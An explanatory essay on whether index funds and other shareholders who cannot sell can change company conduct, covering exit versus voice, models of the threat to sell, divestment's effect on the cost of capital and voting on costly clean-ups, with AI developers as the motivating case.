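# Whether shareholders who cannot sell can change how companies behave, and what this means for AI safety

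## What is engagement without the option to sell?

Shareholder engagement means trying to change how a company behaves while keeping its shares. Shareholders meet the company's directors, write letters, vote, and put resolutions to the annual meeting. A shareholder who dislikes the result can usually sell. Index funds mostly cannot, because they hold the companies on a published list (the index) and must keep a badly run company for as long as it stays on the list. Whether pressure from such owners changes anything is an open question. Brav, Malenko and Malenko (2022) reviewed the research in *Corporate Governance Implications of the Growth in Indexing* and called the effect of index investing on how companies are run "very much unsettled". This matters for AI safety because an index fund buys shares in an AI developer once that company joins the index, whatever the fund's manager thinks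 of the developer's safety practices.

### Shares, votes and boards

A share is a unit of ownership in a company that gives its owner a claim on profit and, usually, one vote. The company pays its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes first, and what remains belongs to the shareholders, who receive it as dividends or see it raise the price of their shares. Some companies issue a class of shares with ten or more votes each, which can let a founder with a minority of the shares outvote everyone else.

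Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive, sets executives' pay, approves the largest investments and decides how much profit to pay out. Executives normally decide which products to release and how much to test them first. At the annual meeting, shareholders vote on the directors, the auditor, executives' pay and any resolutions that shareholders have submitted. In the United States those resolutions are usually advisory, so a board may ignore one that wins a majority, though it loses some standing with the shareholders who elect it.

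Most of this voting is routine. According to the *2026 Investment Company Fact Book*, the yearbook of the US funds' trade association, ICI, shareholders of the 3,000 largest US public companies considered 26,106 proposals in the year to June 2025. Management submitted 98% of these, and shareholders submitted only 482. Just over half of the shareholders' proposals concerned social and environmental matters, which include human rights, hiring and the safety of a company's operations. US funds voted for management's proposals 92% of the time and for shareholders' proposals 25% of the time. Their support for shareholders' proposals was 48% where the proposal would strengthen shareholders' rights or weaken takeover defences, and 15% where it concerned social and environmental matters.

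### Funds that choose and funds that copy

A fund pools many people's money and buys shares with it. An actively managed fund employs people to choose the shares, and they can sell any of them at any time. An index fund copies an index such as the S&P 500, a list of about 500 large US companies, by buying shares in all of them or in a representative sample. It charges less mainly because it doesn't need anyone to pick stocks.

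Most indexes weight companies by their market value. *The Global Rise of Index-Based Ownership of Firms* (Becker, Fahlenbrach and Mahdikhani, 2026) shows that a fund tracking such an index owns the same fraction of every company in it. If the fund has assets A, a company is worth M, and all the companies in the index are together worth B, the fund invests A × M / B in that company. Dividing by M gives the fraction the fund owns, A / B, which doesn't depend on the company's value. A fund with $100 billion that tracks an index worth $50 trillion therefore owns 0.2% of every company in the index, whether the company is careful or reckless. In practice, index providers mostly count only the shares that are free to trade and leave out founders' and other strategic stakes, so the fund owns the same fraction of each company's tradable shares, not of all its shares.

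A fund normally delegates voting on the shares it holds to the firm that manages it, according to ICI, so the fund's investors do not usually vote those shares themselves. The three largest index-fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street (the Big Three), controlled over 90% of index-fund assets according to *Ownership concentration and institutional investors' governance through voice and exit* (2019). All three have recently begun to return some voting power to their clients. *Shareholder democracy enters its Disney-princess-BuzzFeed-quiz era* (Goswami, 2025) describes programmes in which clients pick a ready-made voting policy, such as one that favours the environment or one that defers to management.

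Estimates of how much of the stock market is indexed depend on what they count. According to ICI, US index funds that invest in domestic shares held 19% of the US market at the end of 2025, up from 11% in 2015, while the share held by actively managed funds fell from 18% to 11%. These figures leave out pension funds and other institutions that copy an index themselves, as well as "closet indexers", which present themselves as active but hold something close to the index. Becker and colleagues cite an estimate by Chinco and Sammon of about twice the official share, inferred from trading around changes to index membership in 2021. *Powering Past Peak Passive* (2024) gives 33.5% for 2021, probably from the same work. A fifth of the US market is best treated as a minimum, and a third is plausible. Worldwide, Becker and colleagues put index ownership at 16.9% of market value in 2023, up from 3.0%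 in 2004.

Estimates for the Big Three also differ. In December 2025 Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* put their holdings at roughly 20% of the US stock market. *The Specter of the Giant Three* traces their average combined stake in S&P 500 companies from 5.2% in 1998 to 20.5% in 2017. Yet the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (2026) has only 15–16% of the S&P 500. Some of the gap may be a matter of averaging: index ownership in the United States is highest at mid-sized companies, so an average that treats all companies alike comes out above one that weights them by value. (These stakes include some actively managed funds and omit other index managers, so they are not a slice of the 19% above.)

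Their share of the votes is larger than their share of the stock because many other shareholders don't vote. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance cites a study in which about 71% of retail shareholders and 9% of institutions abstained. If the owners of a fifth of the shares don't vote, a 20% stake carries 25% of the votes cast. Brav and colleagues, citing work published in 2019, give a similar figure of "over a quarter" of S&P 500 votes.

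### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named the two ways of responding to a failing organisation. Exit means leaving, as when customers buy elsewhere and falling sales alert the managers. Voice means any attempt to change the organisation from within, from a complaint to a campaign. Shareholders exit by selling their shares. The company loses no revenue when they do, because another investor takes over the shares, so selling can put pressure on the company only through the share price.

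Hirschman concluded that the possibility of exit makes people less willing to use voice, but makes the voice they do use more effective. Exit can weaken voice because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though trucks competed with it. The shippers who would have complained loudest had moved to the trucks, and the railway could do without their custom because it had public money behind it. Governments have used this effect on purpose. *Exit strategies*, in strategy+business, repeats Hirschman's remark that Latin American rulers long encouraged their critics to go into voluntary exile. Exit can also make voice more effective, because a complaint from someone who is able to leave is riskier to ignore.

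A shareholder who cannot sell has more reason to speak up but less to threaten the company with. Hirschman's theory does not settle which of these matters more. In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he wrote that his case for voice had been too timid, but he was writing about organisations of every kind, including firms and public services. *Ownership concentration and institutional investors' governance through voice and exit* applies his terms to fund managers, using interviews with investors and companies in the United States and Europe, and concludes that for many institutions voice is now more feasible than exit. This does not mean that voice works, since investors may speak up only because they have no other option.

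### In what sense an investor cannot sell

Index funds avoid selling companies in their index because doing so creates tracking error, a measure of how closely a fund follows its index. Tracking error is usually defined as the standard deviation, over some period, of the fund's return minus the index's return, though fund managers also use the term loosely for the gap itself. Suppose that a fund sells a company that makes up 5% of its index, and the company's shares then return 20 percentage points more than the rest of the index. The fund falls one percentage point behind the index, and its clients bought it so as not to fall behind. Managers also care about much smaller gaps. State Street explains that index funds prefer to trade in the closing auction because a fund's official value uses closing prices, and trading at any other price can produce tracking error.

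A very large pension fund may be stuck in another way. It can often sell its shares in a single company, but it cannot leave the stock market, because its sales would push prices down and it would have nowhere comparable to put the money. Such investors are sometimes called universal owners because they hold so much of the economy that they bear the harm one company does to the others. Universal Asset Owners' *Stewardship at Scale* (2026) points out that an owner of the whole market cannot escape a bad system by selling. For instance, selling one polluter's shares does not protect the farms and insurers in the same portfolio if the pollution continues.

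Other holders are restricted by a contract or by the lack of a market. Founders, staff and early backers of a newly listed company commonly sign a lock-up, which bars them from selling for a set period, often around six months. Shareholders in an unlisted company have no exchange to sell on and may need the company's consent to a private sale. These investors can still have more influence than an index fund with an equal stake. Early backers often negotiate board seats or vetoes when they invest, and managers know the date when a lock-up ends and its signatories can sell.

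Finally, some investors are able to sell but have promised not to, usually because they think they will achieve more as shareholders. They could break that promise, so managers may still consider the possibility of a sale.

Of these shareholders, an index fund is the least free to sell its shares in any one company, but the constraint is not absolute. Fichtner, Heemskerk and Garcia-Bernardo, in *Hidden power of the Big Three*, call the Big Three's holdings "relatively" illiquid and permanent, and researchers can measure how often index funds sell in practice. A fund that holds only a sample of its index has some choice about which companies to include. A fund can also switch to a different index, or its manager can open a new fund that tracks an index without, say, weapons makers, though both are slow and clumsy ways to respond to one company's conduct. Index funds also lend shares, for a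 fee, to investors who sell them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Brav and colleagues point out that this gives index funds part of the gains from selling on bad news.

An index fund's clients can also leave. When they do, the fund sells some of every holding in proportion, so the company they objected to is affected no more than the rest. The pressure falls on the index manager, which loses fees and may respond with more engagement or less, depending on which clients are unhappy.

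### From a private meeting to a lawsuit

The mildest and most common tool of engagement is a private meeting. In a survey by McCahery, Sautner and Starks (2016), which Brav and colleagues summarise, 63% of institutional investors had held discussions with top management, 45% had spoken to directors without managers present, and 35% had proposed specific actions. A letter is slightly stronger because it puts the request on record and the investor can publish it.

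The next option is to vote. Investors can vote for a shareholder proposal, and the result shows the board how many owners share a concern but seldom binds it. Only 16% of the investors in the survey had submitted a proposal. A vote against directors is more personal because it concerns their jobs, but a director with no rival candidate may keep the seat despite a poor result. Of the investors surveyed, 53% had voted against management as a form of engagement, and 18% had publicised their dissent.

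Shareholders can press harder still by supporting a rival slate, a set of candidates whom a dissatisfied shareholder puts up against the board's own. Hedge funds usually start these contests, and index managers can decide them but rarely side with the challenger. Semafor, citing the data firm Diligent, reports that Vanguard voted for 8.6% of dissident nominees at companies in the Russell 3000 (a broad US index), State Street for 11% and BlackRock for 14%. As a last resort, investors can sue, for example when directors have breached their duties or misled investors. Unlike an advisory vote, a court order can compel a company to act, but the investor has to show that somebody broke the law, and evidence of poor judgement is rarely enough to do so.

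In the same survey, 49% of the investors questioned had sold shares because they were unhappy with a company's performance, and 39% because they were unhappy with its governance. Index funds cannot sell for either reason.

### What counts as success

Suppose an investor asks a warehouse company to reduce worker injuries. The company might publish its injury rate, which is a disclosure, or set a target, which is a promise. It might slow its conveyor belts and hire safety staff, which is a changed practice. Or fewer workers might get hurt, which is the changed outcome the investor wanted. Each can happen without the next. A company can set a target and miss it, or improve its own injury rate by handing the dangerous work to a contractor, whose workers get hurt instead. Because disclosures are easy to count and outcomes are hard to measure, a tally of successful engagements may consist largely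 of promises.

Even a real improvement may not be due to the investor. Perhaps a regulator was about to make injury reports compulsory, or the company had already ordered the slower belts because accidents were costing it money. The investor's effect is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done if nobody had asked (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it from similar companies that received no request. If 60 of 100 companies grant a request, and 50 of 100 similar companies take the same step unprompted, the request accounts for about 10 of the 60.

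That comparison is less reliable the more the groups differ, and investors do not choose their targets at random. An investor that picks companies that seem ready to agree will look more persuasive than it is. One that picks companies after an unusually bad year will see many of them improve anyway, because such years tend not to repeat. Counting granted requests can also understate investors' influence, because a board that expects its largest shareholders to object may drop a plan before any of them writes a letter.

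## How can a threat to sell discipline managers?

A board may also change its plans because it expects a large shareholder to sell otherwise. Economists call this governance by exit. When the threat works, the shareholder keeps its shares, so the effect doesn't appear in trading records. The shareholder doesn't need votes or contact with the company, because it would be selling only to avoid a loss. An index fund that has to keep its shares can't influence companies this way.

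### A model with one large shareholder

Admati and Pfleiderer (2009), in *The “Wall Street Walk” and Shareholder Activism*, modelled the threat to sell as a game between a manager and one large shareholder. (The "Wall Street walk" is slang for selling instead of complaining.) The manager first decides whether to do something that benefits him at the shareholders' expense, such as overpaying for a rival to run a bigger company. The large shareholder finds out before other investors do, and either sells or keeps its shares. If it sells, other investors cannot be sure whether it is reacting to the manager's decision or just needs cash, so they lower the price somewhat. Part of the manager's pay depends on that price, and he foresees all this when he decides.

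Suppose that a share is worth $100 if the manager avoids a bad acquisition and $90 if he makes it, and that making it is worth $1.5 million to him personally. He will sell 200,000 shares this year, before investors learn what he did, and another 100,000 afterwards. If no shareholder is informed, his choice doesn't affect this year's price. The acquisition then costs him $10 on each of the 100,000 later shares, or $1 million. This is less than the $1.5 million he gains, so he goes ahead.

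The example now adds a large shareholder who sees the acquisition coming. Other investors know that this shareholder has a 25% chance of needing to sell to raise cash. They also expect 20% of managers to misbehave whatever the threat, because some managers gain far more from misconduct than others. The shareholder therefore sells in 40% of cases, 20% because of misconduct and 20% (a quarter of the remaining 80%) because it needs cash. Half of sales follow misconduct, so the price after a sale is $95. If the shareholder keeps its shares, investors infer that the manager behaved, and the price is $100.

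A manager who misbehaves this year gets $95 a share. One who behaves can expect $98.75, because there is still a 25% chance that the shareholder sells for its own reasons. The difference of $3.75 a share comes to $750,000 on 200,000 shares.

| Cost of the acquisition to the manager | No informed shareholder | Informed shareholder who can sell |
|---|---|---|
| On 200,000 shares sold this year | $0 | $750,000 |
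| On 100,000 shares sold later | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $1,750,000 |

The acquisition now costs him more than the $1.5 million he would gain, so he drops it. The threat is credible because a shareholder who knows the shares are worth $90 gains by selling them at $95.

In general, let D be the harm per share, *e* and *l* the numbers of shares the manager sells early and late, *p* the chance that the large shareholder sells for unrelated reasons, and K and S the prices after it keeps and after it sells. Misconduct costs the manager

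*l* × D + *e* × (1 − *p*) × (K − S).

The second term is the threat of exit. It shrinks as *p* rises, both directly and because investors infer less from each sale, which brings S closer to K. It disappears if the manager has no shares to sell early and no bonus tied to this year's price.

The threat to sell can make matters worse when shareholders want an action that the manager finds burdensome. Suppose that overhauling a company's factories would add between $2 and $10 to the value of a share. Everyone can see whether the overhaul happens, but only the large shareholder learns how much it is worth. Without that shareholder, investors assume every overhaul is worth the average, say $6, so a manager who requires a price rise of at least $4 will go ahead even with a $2 overhaul. With an informed shareholder, a small overhaul triggers a sale, the price rises by perhaps $3, and the manager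 doesn't go ahead. Shareholders lose an improvement worth $2 a share. If the action is harmful, the shareholder instead sells in response to the most harmful versions, which are the ones most worth deterring. Extra safety testing is a burdensome action if it protects a company's value but delays a launch its managers are keen on. Admati and Pfleiderer also found that giving the large shareholder more private information does not necessarily strengthen the threat.

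The threat to sell disciplines managers only for conduct that affects the share price. If a company harms outsiders without reducing its own profits, an informed shareholder gains nothing by selling, and a sale for reasons of conscience affects the company only to the extent that it raises the company's cost of capital.

### Why staying can also be a signal

Managers who care about this year's share price may cut research or training that would pay off only later, because the spending lowers current earnings. Edmans (2009), in *Blockholder Trading, Market Efficiency, and Managerial Myopia*, argued that such managers need shareholders who could sell but choose not to, rather than shareholders who would never sell.

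In his model, a company reports poor earnings, and investors cannot tell whether the business is bad or has invested heavily for the future. Suppose its shares are equally likely to be worth nothing or $100 each, so the price is $50. A large shareholder (a blockholder) can pay to investigate. If the investigation is right 80% of the time and other investors could see whether the shareholder then sold, the price would rise to $80 if it kept its shares and fall to $20 if it sold. In the model, other people's trades partly hide the shareholder's, so the price moves in the same direction but by less. A manager who has invested well therefore has less to fear from reporting poor earnings.

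Keeping shares has this effect only if the shareholder was free to sell them. Edmans writes that "the power of loyalty relies on the threat of exit". If a shareholder would have kept the shares whatever the investigation found, other investors learn nothing when it keeps them.

The size of the stake matters too. Edmans assumes that investors cannot easily bet against a company whose shares they don't own, so they profit from bad news by selling shares they already have. A bigger stake gives its owner more to sell, and so more reason to investigate. Past a certain size the effect reverses, because so few shares are left in other hands that the market is too thin for the blockholder to sell the whole stake. A medium-sized stake therefore works best, whereas in many theories of voice a bigger stake is always better. Edmans cites research in which 96% of US companies had at least one shareholder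 with 5% or more, while only a fifth of large companies had one with 20%. Most blockholders, then, are too small to control a company but big enough for their selling to matter. Non-voting shares can have this effect too, so the mechanism could work at a company whose founder controls the vote.

Several medium-sized blockholders may discipline managers better than one. Edmans and Manso (2011) argue in *Governance Through Trading and Intervention* that divided ownership weakens intervention, because each shareholder hopes another will take the trouble. But it strengthens the threat to sell. A single informed shareholder would sell slowly to protect the price, whereas several compete to sell first, so the price reflects bad news sooner. Less informed funds, other than index funds, may add to the pressure by selling too. In *The Wall Street Stampede* (Cvijanović, Dasgupta and Zachariadis, 2021),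 mutual funds react strongly when an informed blockholder sells, so one exit sets off others and managers have more to fear from the first.

But investors who are free to sell cannot always credibly threaten to do so. Most of them manage other people's money, and a fund manager who sells shares in a disappointing company may be admitting to clients that buying them was a mistake. Dasgupta and Piacentino show in *The Wall Street Walk when Blockholders Compete for Flows* that the threat loses credibility when money managers compete for clients. The threat is stronger when managers have more of their own money at stake.

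### Which conditions an index fund fails

These models need a shareholder who knows something other investors don't, a market liquid enough to absorb a large sale without the price collapsing immediately, a manager who cares about the price, and a shareholder free to keep or sell. An index fund usually meets the liquidity condition, since shares in large companies trade heavily. Whether the manager cares about the price depends on his pay and his own shareholding, not on who the other shareholders are.

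An index fund does not meet the condition of being free to choose its trades. It trades in response to its clients' deposits and withdrawals and changes to the index, so other investors learn nothing about the company from its trades. If the large shareholder in the example above were an index fund, the share price would be the same whether or not it sold. The threat of a sale would not deter the manager, so the acquisition would again cost him $1 million and he would go ahead with it.

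An index fund mostly fails the information condition as well. An index manager may learn a good deal in meetings with a company, but it cannot act on bad news by selling. In Edmans's model, the profit from selling pays for the investigation, so an investor who cannot sell has less reason to investigate, though it may have other reasons, such as deciding how to vote. Lending shares to investors who bet on a price fall gives the index manager no bargaining power, because the borrower decides when to sell.

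Companies owned partly by index funds still face the threat, because active managers, hedge funds and founders' families also own shares and can sell them. The models imply that the index fund's own stake adds nothing to the pressure.

### What happens when shares become easier or harder to sell

Researchers cannot observe a threat that nobody carries out, so *Exit as Governance* (Bharath, Jayaraman and Nagar, 2013) studied events that suddenly changed how easily shareholders could sell. If the threat of exit disciplines managers, these events should affect a company's value most when it has large blockholders. The paper measured value by Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of its assets.

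The Asian and Russian financial crises of the late 1990s began abroad but made US shares harder to trade. During those crises, a one-standard-deviation increase in blockholders' ownership went with a fall in Q of about 4.1%. In early 2001, American exchanges made trading cheaper by quoting prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, and the same increase in ownership went with a rise in Q of about 7.1%. The same test on earlier periods of equal length with no such event showed no comparable effect, so a trend already under way is an unlikely explanation. The study also found a fall of 2.5% in the 2008 crisis, but gives this result less weight because that crisis damaged American companies in many other ways.

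These results could have a simpler cause. Where blockholders own much of a company, fewer of its shares trade, so a general loss of liquidity might lower its price even if its managers behave the same way. Easier trading might also help investors who intervene, by letting them build a stake cheaply before a campaign. Bharath and colleagues therefore looked for patterns that only exit would produce. The effect was much stronger where managers' wealth depended on the share price, which exit models predict but intervention models do not. It persisted at companies whose managers were well protected against intervention, and it was stronger at companies with plenty of cash, where managers have more opportunity to waste money.

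Those checks make exit a plausible explanation, but the outcome is still a market valuation rather than an observed change in conduct. *Blockholder Exit Threats and Financial Reporting Quality* studies an outcome closer to conduct. It finds that companies facing a stronger threat of exit produced more reliable accounts, and that the link was again stronger where managers' wealth was tied to the share price. More reliable accounting is an improvement, but it is very different from making a factory or product safer.

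Other research suggests that making shares easier to sell can also discourage shareholders from using voice. *The Effect of Liquidity on Governance* (Edmans, Fang and Zur, 2013) also used a sudden change in liquidity. According to Bharath and colleagues' summary of its results, easier trading encourages investors to build large stakes, but makes those who have done so more likely to choose exit over voice. *Liquidity and Governance* (Back, Li and Ljungqvist, 2013) concluded that liquidity harms governance on average. It used three outside sources of change in liquidity, including closures and mergers of brokerage firms, and four measures of activism, among them hedge-fund campaigns and shareholder proposals opposed to management. Activism rose when shares became harder to sell and fell when they became easier to sell.

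Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Back and colleagues counted interventions, so they would not have counted a manager who behaved well for fear of a sale as a success. Bharath and colleagues measured value, which could reflect either exit or voice. Both sets of results are consistent with easier selling replacing some voice with exit, but they don't show which does more to change what companies do.

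### What investors do when they are unhappy

Actual sales are easier to observe than threats. In *Voting with their feet*, Parrino, Sias and Starks (2003) studied American companies that forced out their chief executives between 1982 and 1993. In the year before the dismissal, institutions' combined stake in the company and the number of institutions holding shares both fell, though selling was "far from universal". This could be because sales put pressure on boards, or because poor results separately led investors to sell and directors to act.

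The link seems to have weakened since. *Voting with their feet or activism?* (Helwege, Intintoli and Zhang, 2012) compared 1982–1994 with 1995–2006 and found that selling had become a less common response to poor management, while activist investors had a significant effect on chief executives' turnover in both periods. Fewer sales don't necessarily mean a weaker threat, because a fully effective threat would produce none. But the finding counts against treating exit as the main way modern shareholders get a chief executive replaced.

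Investors reported using both exit and voice in the survey quoted earlier, *Behind the Scenes* (McCahery, Sautner and Starks, 2016). According to the paper's introduction, the 143 respondents were mostly very large institutions with a long-term focus. They saw the two as complements and usually tried to intervene before they considered selling. Texas McCombs' *The Threat of Exit*, a summary from Starks's university, reports that 42% thought a threat to sell, even an unspoken one, could change how managers behave.

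The 42% measures what investors believe, and investors have some reason to overrate their own influence. Managers might have answered differently. The order of events is more informative, since it matches Hirschman's idea that the possibility of exit gives force to a complaint. An institution that asks for a change and may sell if it doesn't get one is combining a complaint with the possibility of exit. An index fund can make the same request, but the company's managers know the fund will still own the shares next year.

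### Whether a captive shareholder speaks up

Hirschman's other point, that the chance to leave discourages voice, suggests that shareholders who cannot sell should be more active owners than those who can. Edmans cites a similar argument by the economist Amar Bhide, who wrote in 1993 that liquid markets harm governance by letting shareholders sell instead of fixing problems. The results of Back and colleagues support him, as does the survey by McCahery and colleagues, which found that long-term investors, and investors less concerned about liquidity, intervened more intensively.

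However, this evidence comes from investors whose position differs from an index fund's. The hedge funds that became more active when trading grew harder had chosen their companies and could still sell at a somewhat worse price. This does not show that an investor that never chose the company and cannot sell at all would be more active still, since it could also do nothing. Suppose it owns 5% of a company and spends $1 million on a campaign that raises the company's value by $10 million. Its own shares gain $500,000, so it loses $500,000 overall, while the other shareholders gain $9.5 million without spending anything. Being unable to sell removes an alternative to voice, but the investor must still pay for the campaign, and an index manager's fees may give it even less reason to do so.

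Boards may have one less reason to distrust advice from a shareholder who cannot sell. A shareholder who can trade on what it learns may want the company to make decisions that help its trading but hurt the business. *Weak Governance by Informed Active Shareholders* (Goldman and Wang, 2021) describes conditions under which such a shareholder supports a takeover that destroys value or opposes one that would create it, so that giving the shareholder more influence makes the company worth less. An index fund does not seek such trading profits.

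How much being unable to sell weakens an investor in private talks with a board depends on what else the investor can do. *Soft Shareholder Activism* (Levit, 2018) models investors who cannot impose their ideas and have to persuade the board. In the model, the threat of a public campaign makes these talks more productive, but the option to sell helps only if the proposal is riskier than carrying on as before, or if voice is ineffective. An index manager that can credibly threaten an embarrassing vote may therefore lose little by being unable to sell. That threat is much weaker at a company whose founder can outvote everyone else, so the option to sell would be worth more to the index manager there than almost anywhere else.

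## If a goal costs profit, does selling or staying do more?

The models of exit described above assume that investors want a higher share price, but some shareholders want things that may lower it, such as less pollution or slower and safer development of a risky product. If a company spends $5 a share on filters that benefit only its neighbours, its shares lose about $5. A profit-minded shareholder who hears of the plan early will sell, so the threat of exit discourages the manager from buying the filters. An investor who wants the filters can't easily use the same threat, because the shares are worth more without the filters and other investors will happily buy the shares.

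### How selling could raise a company's costs

Divestment means selling shares because of what a company does. The company loses no revenue when its shares are sold, so *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) considers two indirect ways a sale could change its conduct.

When shareholders sell out of concern for society, the new owners are unlikely to run the company better, because they probably care less about society than the sellers do. Selling can also lose a vote that the sellers would have won by staying. If holders of 55% of the shares favour a clean-up and a fifth of those shares pass to investors who oppose it, support falls to 44%.

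Selling a factory can have much the same result. Powell (2026), in *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?*, describes a study by Duchin, Gao and Xu of 888 sales involving 1,105 polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020. Pollution at those plants did not fall detectably compared with similar plants that were not sold, although the sellers' environmental ratings rose. Pressure from investors who keep their shares may therefore also fail to cut pollution, because a company can satisfy them by selling its dirtiest plant.

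Selling can also affect a company through its cost of capital, the yearly return that investors require to finance it. Sellers have to lower the price to attract buyers, and a buyer who pays less for the same future profits earns a higher return. The company then has to offer that higher return on new investments. It would build a plant that it expects to return 8.5% if its investors require 8%, but not if they require 9%. Divestment could therefore shrink a harmful company if enough investors take part.

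### How many investors would have to sell

Berk and van Binsbergen estimate the effect with a standard model of share prices in which some investors refuse to hold "dirty" companies and everyone else cares only about risk and return. The gap between the cost of capital of dirty and clean companies widens by approximately

MRP × V × γ / (1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²).

MRP is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return investors expect from shares over safe assets. V is the fraction of the stock market's value made up by dirty companies, γ is the fraction of investors' wealth held by those who refuse to own dirty shares, and ρ is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares. This version of the formula assumes dirty shares are about as volatile as the market.

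Berk and van Binsbergen set the market risk premium at 6%. They count as dirty the companies that belong to FTSE's broad US index but not to its ethical version, FTSE4Good. These made up 27% of the market's value, and their returns had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the clean companies. For γ they use 2%, the share of mutual-fund assets in ESG funds, which choose companies by environmental, social and governance criteria. The result is

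6% × 27% × 0.02 / 0.98 × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0045%.

That is a little under half a basis point, where one basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. The paper's figure is 0.44 basis points. A company that had to offer investors an 8% return would now have to offer roughly 8.0045%, which wouldn't change its decision about any plant.

The effect is small because a small incentive is enough to get ordinary investors to hold more dirty shares. When 2% of investors sell, the other 98% each have to buy only slightly more. And since dirty and clean shares mostly rise and fall together, swapping one for the other adds little risk. Only γ varies in the table.

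| Share of investors' wealth that refuses dirty companies | Increase in the cost-of-capital gap, in basis points |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.45 |
| 33% (the highest industry estimate) | 11 |
| 50% | 22 |
| 82% | 100 |

Changing the correlation makes much less difference. If dirty and clean shares moved independently (ρ = 0), the effect of 2% of investors would still be only 3.3 basis points. A campaign against a single company does no better. Suppose a company is worth 1% of the market, and its shares are twice as volatile as the market and have a correlation of 0.5 with other shares. If 2% of investors refused to hold it, it would pay about 0.4 basis points more for capital. This estimate includes a variance term that the short formula leaves out.

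Evidence from share prices is consistent with a small effect but too imprecise to rule out a larger one. Berk and van Binsbergen examined companies that joined or left FTSE4Good between 2002 and 2021. Joining was associated with a price rise of 0.24%, which was not statistically different from zero. Because a share price reflects decades of profits, a rise of that size would correspond to a fall in the cost of capital of around a basis point or less. According to Powell, Berk and van Binsbergen acknowledge that their test has close to a 50% chance of getting the direction of the effect wrong.

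The best-known campaign, the boycott of South Africa under apartheid, doesn't seem to have moved prices either. *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* cites a 1999 study by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, which found no discernible effect on the value of companies with ties to the country or on South African financial markets. The study measured prices, so it cannot show whether the boycott helped to end apartheid by other means, such as stigmatising companies or the government.

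### Why a vote can do what a sale cannot

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare selling with voting in a model of polluting companies. Each company does harm worth *h* to the world and can stop by spending *d*, so society gains from a clean-up whenever *h* is greater than *d*. The harm is spread so widely that no investor notices a personal share of it. (This leaves out the universal owner's concern for the rest of its portfolio.)

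A purely selfish investor would therefore do nothing. The model assumes that investors are at least slightly altruistic, so when making a decision they value a $1 gain to other people at λ dollars, with λ between 0 and 1. It also assumes that investors are fully diversified, that they vote directly on whether a company cleans up, and that the company must obey the result. Each investor votes as if their own vote will decide the outcome, since it makes no difference otherwise.

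Suppose that an investor owns a fraction *s* of a company. If the company cleans up, the investor loses *s* × *d*. Everyone else gains *h* from the cleaner environment but loses the rest of the cost, (1 − *s*) × *d*. The investor votes for the clean-up if

λ × [*h* − (1 − *s*) × *d*] > *s* × *d*.

A diversified investor owns a tiny fraction of each company, so *s* and the right-hand side are both close to zero. Any positive λ is then enough for the investor to vote for the clean-up whenever *h* is greater than *d*. If such investors hold most of the votes, the company does what is best for society.

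Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 had to choose between incinerating a toxic chemical called PFOA and releasing it into the Ohio River. Incineration would have cost $19 million, and later estimates put the harm from pollution at $350 million. DuPont chose to pollute. An investor with $500,000 spread across today's US stock market would own about one hundred-millionth of such a company. If shareholders voted to incinerate, that investor would lose 19 cents and society would gain a net $331 million.

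If every company cleans up, the cents lost on each add up for someone who owns shares in thousands of them. The benefits add up too, so the condition for voting yes stays the same, but only if investors value each extra dollar equally. If each additional dollar lost hurts more than the last, investors may vote against cleaning up all their companies at once, even though society would gain.

Selling costs an investor who cares about pollution much more than voting does, because a vote makes every shareholder contribute, as a tax would. In the model, if a fraction μ of investors refuse to hold polluters, a polluter's market value falls by μ × *d*. Managers who want to maximise the share price then switch to clean production until clean and dirty companies sell for the same price. The clean companies earn less profit for that price because they have paid for the clean-up. Investors who insist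 on owning them therefore accept a lower return on their whole portfolio, while selfish investors buy the more profitable polluters.

As a result, nobody divests in the model unless some investors are altruistic enough to bear most of the clean-up cost themselves. Specifically, if λ × *h* is below three-quarters of *d* for every investor, nobody sells and no company cleans up. With DuPont's figures, this happens if every investor values a dollar to other people at less than about four cents. Divestors may also break their word, because once companies have switched, each divestor would do better by quietly buying shares in the remaining polluters.

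Selling has an advantage when most investors are entirely selfish, because a vote then achieves nothing, while an altruistic minority that sells its shares may still get some companies to clean up. But in the model, divestment can also cause clean-ups that cost more than the harm they prevent, because an investor's reasons for taking part differ from what is best for society.

### Whether the model's conditions hold

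The calculation shows that a diversified investor gives up almost nothing by voting for a worthwhile clean-up, but such votes may not decide what companies do. In the United States, shareholder proposals are usually advisory, and most fail. Broccardo and colleagues report that the share of environmental and social proposals winning a majority rose from 3% in 2016 to 20% in the first half of 2021. ICI's more recent figures show low support, which suggests that the rise did not last.

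Low support need not mean that most investors are selfish, because fund managers cast most of the votes. In the model, people vote on their own preferences. Index fund investors closely resemble the model's diversified owners, but the fund's votes reflect their preferences only if the manager finds out what they want, lets them vote themselves, or advertises a voting policy and attracts investors who agree with it. Someone also has to pay to put a proposal on the ballot. If that costs $1 million in the DuPont example, only investors who value a dollar to others at more than about 0.3 cents would put money into a fund that paid for it, which is still a low threshold but much higher than the one for voting.

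A controlling shareholder usually has a large financial stake, and so bears more of any lost profit. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont in 1984, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million. They would have supported it only if they valued a dollar to others at more than about one cent. For a founder with a 40% stake, the threshold would be just over two cents. Broccardo and colleagues stress that the Bronfman example is hypothetical and that they have no evidence the family took part in the decision.

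These thresholds are low only because the harm at DuPont was 18 times the cost of preventing it. If the harm had been $30 million instead of $350 million, the founder with 40% would have had to value a dollar to others at about 41 cents to support incineration, while diversified investors would still have voted for it. A controlling holder is therefore most likely to block improvements that are worth making but expensive relative to the harm they prevent. Broccardo and colleagues note that a founder who expects shareholders to demand costly changes may give the company a dual-class voting structure from the start.

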